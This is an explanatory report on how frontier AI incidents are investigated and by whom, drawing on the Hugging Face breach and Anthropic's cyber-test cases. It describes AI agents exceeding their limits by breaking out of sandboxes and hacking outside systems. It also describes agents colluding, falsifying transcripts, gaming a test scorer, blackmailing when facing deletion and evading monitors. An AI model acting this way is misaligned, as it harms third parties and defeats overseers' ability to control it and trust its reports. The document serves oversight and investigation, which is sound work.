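# Who should investigate frontier AI failures: government experts, private auditors or competing private regulators

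## What an investigation of an AI failure requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a system in which a model acts on its own over many steps, such as browsing the web, running code and logging into accounts. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed limits set by its operator, and a near miss is an event that could easily have become one but did not. After a serious incident, someone has to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. It is a federal agency that investigates accidents and has no power to regulate. There are three main proposals for who should investigate frontier AI incidents.

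Some people want governments to employ their own investigators and engineers. A government agency could demand evidence, if the law allows it, and would not depend on developers for business. Others would rely on private auditors, the outside firms and nonprofits that a developer or a government hires to examine a developer. Some auditors already have relevant experience. METR, for instance, is a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has investigated incidents at developers' invitation. A third proposal is a regulatory market, in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that government licenses and supervises. US state proposals call such a regulator an independent verification organization (IVO). Supporters hope that competition for clients will attract skilled people and keep methods up to date. All three arrangements run some risk of capture, in which an overseer's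 judgment shifts towards the interests of those it oversees or depends on. Which of them could work depends a good deal on what investigators need to do.

### Investigation, audit, evaluation and law enforcement

An investigator, an auditor, an evaluator and a prosecutor may all ask a developer for the same files, but for different purposes.

| Activity | Question | Timing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
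| Investigation | What happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat? | After an event | An account of causes, with recommendations |
| Audit | Does the developer meet a stated standard or keep its own commitments? | On a schedule | A finding on compliance |
| Evaluation | What can a model do, or what does it tend to do? | Often before release | Test results |
| Law enforcement | Did someone break the law, and what follows? | After a suspected offence | A charge, penalty or order |

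Audits and evaluations look for problems that somebody thought of in advance. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. An investigation can find such a gap because it starts from what happened. Unlike a prosecution, which needs a person or company to answer for an offence, it may end with a cause for which nobody is liable.

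The word "incident" has no settled meaning. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions, including that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, cover only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. Legal definitions also differ, and they determine which events a developer must report.

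### Where the cause can lie

Investigators look for the root cause or causes of an incident, the conditions in training, design, oversight or organisation without which it would not have happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for finding them that borrows from accident research. Aviation's scheme for classifying human error starts with the unsafe act and works back through its preconditions and the supervision of the crew to the organisation. The framework likewise treats an agent's failure as the end of a chain of causes.

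System factors are the parts of that chain that stay the same wherever the agent runs: the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes inputs and outputs between the model, the user and the tools). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with more permissions than the job needs, or a web page that contains an attacker's instructions. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident and occur when the agent overlooks an input, misreads it, makes a bad decision or carries out an action incorrectly. The framework uses "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour and does not assume that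 agents think as people do.

The EchoLeak case illustrates how much an outsider can learn from public information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Outside researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public notices, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the scaffolding had neither filtered the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output, but not whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or had told them apart and complied anyway. To settle that, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

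On 28 July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, with a list of questions that go further into the model's behaviour. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post from a team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses "propensity" to mean what a model will try to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's questions in two groups. The first group concerns the event: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it took steps to deceive people, whether several instances colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group concerns the root cause: whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a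 model by rewarding success, strengthened the behaviour, whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably deal with the cause.

Even a complete record of the incident cannot show whether an AI model would behave worse in other circumstances, so somebody has to run the model again. This requirement sets much of the work apart from ordinary inquiries, and is one reason METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth.

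### From evidence to recommendations

An investigation begins with preserving evidence, which must include more than a copy of the conversation. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component: prompts, outside text that the agent read, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), its actions, and time stamps. They also want a record of the tools, including their versions, permissions, errors, and state before and after the agent used them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics", adds snapshots of the file system to the list. Much of this work calls for a digital forensics specialist who knows how to secure records and check that they are complete.

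Investigators need to act quickly because developers delete data. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing from approved customers unless the law required it. If an incident affects one of these customers, investigators may be unable to reconstruct it fully.

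After securing the records, investigators reconstruct what the agents did, which can mean searching millions of transcripts. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. For this search, it used an AI agent to go through roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these only in August, while assembling material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

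The fourth incident came to light because an outside party was about to receive the files. The reconstruction depended on a model from the same family as the ones under investigation, so whoever checks such work has to know how automated reviewers fail. Each run in the Anthropic cases contains roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, and reading one takes security expertise and some familiarity with how agents behave.

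The third step is resampling, which means rerunning the model under altered conditions. The investigator restarts the model from a chosen point in the transcript, edits the evidence it sees and checks whether its actions change. The investigator needs the same model version, settings and environment as in the incident, and people who can design experiments on language models. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's chain of thought repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. In July Anthropic took those statements more or less at face value and judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures. Resampling later gave evidence against that judgment. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged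 more possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Another of the cases shows the risk of relying on a single transcript. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

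Reruns can also clear a model of suspected misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* separates misalignment, where a system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. The post collects ten cases of alarming behaviour for which researchers found a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of test runs when it faced deletion, but the figure fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its own goals. A rerun may not match the original conditions, though. The agent may have used live outside services that nobody can restore, and a model may behave differently in a replica than in the real system. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models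 did so about 30% of the time, but Anthropic was cautious about how far those rates apply to real systems.

Tracing the behaviour back to training or design is harder still. An investigator needs training data, records of human feedback, the reinforcement learning environments and logs of what changed between versions. METR proposes that outside researchers run classifiers over the training data to count how often similar behaviour occurred there. For a deeper inquiry, it suggests ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to measure its influence. This work requires people who have trained large models, and it may not find the cause. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case. It found examples in transcripts from training, but their rate did not rise as training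 went on. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

An investigator who finds no explanation in the training data can still find a root cause in the organisation's decisions. Anthropic's models reached the internet because tests built by one outside partner were misconfigured, and the company believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. An investigator would want to know who was supposed to check the network settings, who approved running the models without their usual safeguards, and why an incident in January went unnoticed until August. Sidhu and colleagues list the documents relevant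 to such questions: records of design changes and safeguards, risk registers, oversight structures, and the routes by which staff seek approval or raise an alarm. Investigators have to fill the gaps by interviewing staff, and METR includes interviews in the access it asks for. This work requires an accident investigator's skill in questioning people and tracing a decision through a company.

An investigation should end with recommendations and a check that somebody has acted on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, and announces changes. The company later reported more thorough monitoring, hardened test environments and new requirements for partners. When it ran its monitors on the original transcripts, the live monitors that block actions caught the behaviour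 reliably. But the new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. Either kind would have satisfied a recommendation to "add monitoring", so whoever follows up needs the engineering skill to test the remedy and enough standing to insist on a better one. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

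### What existing investigators can and cannot do

A cybersecurity forensic team can secure the logs, trace stolen credentials and establish how an intruder got in. When the intruder is an AI model, the team's methods are less able to explain why the model acted as it did, and the remedy depends on the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that requires a user's approval for destructive commands should be enough. If the model was deliberately subverting oversight, it will find a way around the filter.

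Accident investigators are used to long causal chains and to the ways organisations fail, but they lack the means to experiment on a model. Their experience of people can also mislead them, since a model may not have coherent, human-like motives. Machine learning researchers have gaps too. Much of the work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal processes, has dealt with single steps of computation or single pieces of reasoning, while an agent's run may contain hundreds of actions. A competent investigation therefore needs a team with both kinds of expertise, though how many people have the rarer skills is disputed.

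### METR's count of 44 incidents

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others fabricated results.

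METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases. Eighteen came from METR's own capability evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting ones in a quick review after finding more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. The companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A Claude model scored each case for how far the agent had overreached and how deceptive it had been.

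The number therefore counts only known cases and is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split may reflect what each company chose to publish more than how its models behaved. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead search open sources for real-world cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, because behaviour in tests may not occur in ordinary use.

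Even the minimum of 44 incidents is a lot to investigate in full, since METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It proposes that companies log all such incidents, investigate the most serious in depth and use narrower first inquiries to get basic facts out sooner. The cases it had collected by June 2026 could still be inspected, because no agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, although five cases involved steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure and protect them accordingly.

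## How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to do this. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and a more persistent model that it kept for internal research.

Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI ran its own investigation with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate as well. METR published the outsiders' account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. Together, the two accounts are the fullest public record so far of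 outsiders investigating an incident inside a frontier developer.

### Three people, six days

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company had linked its agents to the breach, and started work on its premises that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August, making six days on site. They did some of the writing elsewhere.

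OpenAI paid the team nothing, in line with METR's standard policy. But the policy allows free credits for running a developer's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly for investigating incidents. A public agency that wanted to repeat the analysis would need a budget for computing as well as salaries. It would also need the developer's cooperation or a substitute for it, because GPT-5.6 Sol's anti-hacking filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the team a version without them.

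The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled items on METR's July list and covered the agents' models, instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later.

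METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the internal model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Outsiders cannot check this, though the notes show where many of the cuts are.

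OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is useful because a list of redactions would not have revealed this pressure.

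### What the team could read and run

By the end, the team had two large sets of records. The first contained 1.2 million entries, making up more than 70,000 messages and files, from an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. The second contained about 1,300 transcripts with the models' chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

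The investigators also could not run the internal model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the team that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out resampling, which had led Anthropic to revise its view of the Mythos 5 case, and left the investigators with only the records of what the internal model had written and done. OpenAI had a good reason to lock the model away, but testing a model after a serious incident requires a secure place to run it, and nobody had one ready.

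Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. OpenAI raised the team's token limit from 40 million a minute on the first visit to 400 million a minute on the last. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings.

This meant that one of the two models involved in the attack was helping to investigate it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another reviewing agent overlooked a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They found no case of a reviewing agent lying, but doubted that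 they would have caught one. They also judged that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, which seems right given the volume of records. Findings that the team could check against the messages themselves are therefore more reliable than claims about what the agents never or rarely did.

The records were also incomplete, because restarts of the agents' environments had erased the records of a small share of their activity. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way but cannot rule it out.

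### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had intended each to work in isolation. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but ethical reservations rarely changed what they did. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

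METR believes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and return a hidden string as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the strings without completing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

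OpenAI's own accounts differ in emphasis from METR's. In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that had gone after test solutions in Hugging Face's database. The technical report it published in August still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. A blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), comes closer to METR's view. It explains that many agents were still attacking days after they had the right string because they were reasoning about the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers out of reach might deter an agent trying to steal them but would do little about one that already has the answer and is trying to study the scorer.

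The accounts also seem to conflict over tampering. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents falsified the recorded result of a command. The falsifications were all small and easy to spot. OpenAI said that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two groups may have meant different records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not require it to confirm the company's claims, so the public has no independent answer.

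### How the conclusions changed between visits

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, along with a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries from the board, but the entries arrived late on the final day. The investigators wrote in the draft they submitted on 1 August that they could not draw confident conclusions. If the work had ended on schedule, the public would have received something like that draft.

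Two days later the team proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take much more time, and chose to continue with the existing transcripts as long as the report described the gaps. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could match only three of them to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which left out most of the agents involved.

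For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and collected 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators could match 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced each one. They estimated that their transcripts now covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

The fuller record changed the investigators' account in ways that a closer reading of the earlier record could not have. They learned only on the last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. They also found that they had misunderstood "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages. They had taken it for a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments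 to others. They could then trace which agents had organised much of the work before the attack. All the charts and most of the analysis in the published report use the data from the last visit.

By then the team lacked time more than data. It ran twelve automated searches across the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them, which covered large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks. A larger team could have read that analysis. With the power to demand records, the team might have received the full set sooner, although OpenAI's staff would still have had to assemble it.

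### What the agreement left to OpenAI

Some of the most important questions about the breach were outside the agreement, and the only detailed answers come from the company.

| Subject | Did METR and Redwood investigate? | Did OpenAI report on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions and reasoning, 7 to 13 July | Yes | Yes |
| Message boards in training since May | No | Yes |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July | No | Yes |
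| Effect of training on the behaviour | No | Yes, for some training runs |
| Staff response to early warnings | No | Partly, with a review continuing |
| Whether the remedies work | No | Only its own tests and estimates |

The early warnings matter most for judging OpenAI. The company discloses that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, the security team found that agents had gained administrator access to the software service they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a day before the agents set up the board where they planned the attack. The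 company accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) highlights these signals.

An accident investigator would want to know what the people on call understood on 27 June, whether they knew what colleagues had seen in May, and who approved the restart. The last two decisions fall within the dates OpenAI set for METR, but none of the seven questions was about staff. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not recognise the significance of the message board, and it is still reviewing why.

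After the Hugging Face breach ended, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. METR could not examine that claim or look for other victims. An investigation of the whole incident would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the attack on OpenAI and any attacks on other victims, if only to determine whether they had a common cause.

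OpenAI could search its past training runs, which the outsiders could not. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during one run that contributed to the internal model. Training had rewarded some of these attempts, which may have made the model more likely to repeat them. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. These findings make it plausible that unsolvable tasks and misplaced rewards combined to produce the behaviour. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, as does the estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

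### Objections to the terms, and the reply

Much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's control over the investigation's terms. The investigators' report also appeared on the online forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One commenter there accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive conditions and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and access comparable to the NTSB's, and wanted legislation to require this for incidents above a set severity if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, compared the arrangement to Boeing investigating itself, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, called for systematic investigations.

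Carson's comparison fits OpenAI's technical report better than it fits METR's. The outsiders reached their own view of the motive, published evidence of altered transcripts and described at length what they could not establish. But the comparison is hard to rebut on the company's conduct, because only OpenAI has reported on that in detail. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the same forum, criticizes the company's report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from either its models or its employees. OpenAI's blog post does quote the models, so the remaining gap is the employees' reasoning.

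The reply to the critics is that voluntary access yielded more information, and sooner, than any public body had obtained. The investigators were on site within days, read over a thousand transcripts with the models' reasoning intact, and published four weeks after signing the agreement. They describe OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and consider the investigation an excellent precedent. A company that expected a penalty might have had its lawyers talk to the investigators instead of its researchers.

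That is a fair description of what happened in August 2026, but the comparison is with public bodies as they were then, and is little evidence of what a public body with legal powers and suitable staff could have done. It also depends on the developer continuing to agree to requests. If OpenAI had not offered the last visit, the published report would have relied on transcripts that captured about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, and the investigators would not have known that some of the records were false.

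## Who has legal power to investigate

METR and Redwood Research could read OpenAI's records only because OpenAI had invited them. As of December 2026, no US agency investigates frontier AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates plane crashes, although some bills would create one. Several public bodies can demand some of the evidence, mostly to decide whether a company has broken the law.

| Law or body | What triggers it | What it can compel | Can it send investigators? | Must it publish findings? |
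|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 from 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | A short report | The reporting duty provides for none | No |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk | Documents, information and access to the model | It can evaluate the model | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | Documents, written answers and testimony | It can question staff under oath | No |
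| US Senate committee | The committee's own decision | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Its staff can interview witnesses | No |
| Australian parliamentary committee | A decision of parliament | Documents and witnesses within its reach | It can hold hearings | It normally reports to parliament |
| Super Intelligence Force | Any incident involving a company's models | Nothing under any statute it has cited | No stated power | No |
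| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | A control incident or near miss | Nothing, as they are voluntary | No | No |

### Why California did not require a report

The three state laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to state authorities. Only California's duty is in force so far. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to the same paper.

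According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. They are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

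California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena assessed that category's conditions in July and thought deception was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings in August that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and planned to fool the scorer made that condition easier to meet. The second condition was arguably met too, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception.

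The third condition is the hardest to meet, and is probably why the breach did not qualify. Arnold and Llerena saw only a distant connection between an intrusion with limited financial damage and the mass casualties the law addresses. Someone could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody ordered is itself evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But settling that argument takes the kind of detail a report is supposed to provide, and the developer is the first to judge whether it must file one.

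Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold by the end of November. The breakouts they considered include one in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests. Google told the public almost two months later, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

When an incident qualifies, the required report contains little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. From 2027, California must give its legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary of the reports, which may reveal trends but will not explain a particular failure. Illinois also requires an annual audit of the largest developers, but the audit need not reconstruct any incident.

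### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving a public body an investigator's powers. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cautions against treating that report as proof that the European duty works better than the American ones. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the breach arguably caused none of these. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding.

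The European Commission can investigate providers of general-purpose AI models without waiting for a report. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to produce documents and any further information needed to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine the provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

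In principle, such access would allow the reruns that METR could not do on OpenAI's internal model, if the developer still had a runnable copy. But neither article gives officials a right to enter a developer's offices or requires the Commission to publish what it learns. Investigators trying to find out who ignored a warning would have to rely mostly on written questions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The EU wanted information from the two companies on much the same subjects, so they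 may have received the August requests.

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing the Euronews report, says the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. At that point the Commission had only asked for information, and had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty. It was not public whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions.

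There may first be a legal dispute over what the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, because it generally exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted it more broadly, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That interpretation looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than for the internal model behind most of the agents in the attack. If a court rejected the interpretation, the Commission could lose its claim to the most important records.

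### Enforcers and legislators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have been the original reason for it.

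The FTC has stronger powers to get evidence than any private investigator. It can compel documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and go to court if a company refuses. It could question OpenAI's staff about the early warnings, which METR's agreement did not cover. But it investigates to decide whether a company broke the law, so it may not examine technical causes that do not affect that decision. It also has no duty to publish an account of the incident.

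The Department of Justice announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it is meant to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement across the department, which includes the FBI. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An agent that goes beyond its instructions does not clearly fit any of these categories. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. If a developer's agent breaks into a computer without being told to, prosecutors may struggle to identify a person with that intent.

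Legislators can ask wider questions, and their committees can centre an inquiry on staff decisions and company culture. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. A Senate committee can subpoena records and witnesses, but a company does not have to answer a letter from a single senator. Committees choose what to publish, and their staff are not usually equipped to analyse over a thousand agent transcripts.

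Australia's parliamentary inquiry has similar strengths and limits. The Australian government was itself affected, because an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Australian committees can call witnesses and ask for documents, but they have little means of enforcing a demand for records or staff in California.

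### The Super Intelligence Force

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI breakout. The White House has tried to fill this gap through instructions. In early October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

Anthropic gave the new body its first case. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications, and its systems were not compromised. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip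 in late September and told the police in early October.

On 9 October the task force declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full and noted that it left the enforcement mechanism and penalties unclear. The statement cites an agreement with the leading developers but no statute. Companies that have government contracts or fear new regulation still have good reason to comply. But without a legal basis, the task force would struggle to make a reluctant company hand over transcripts.

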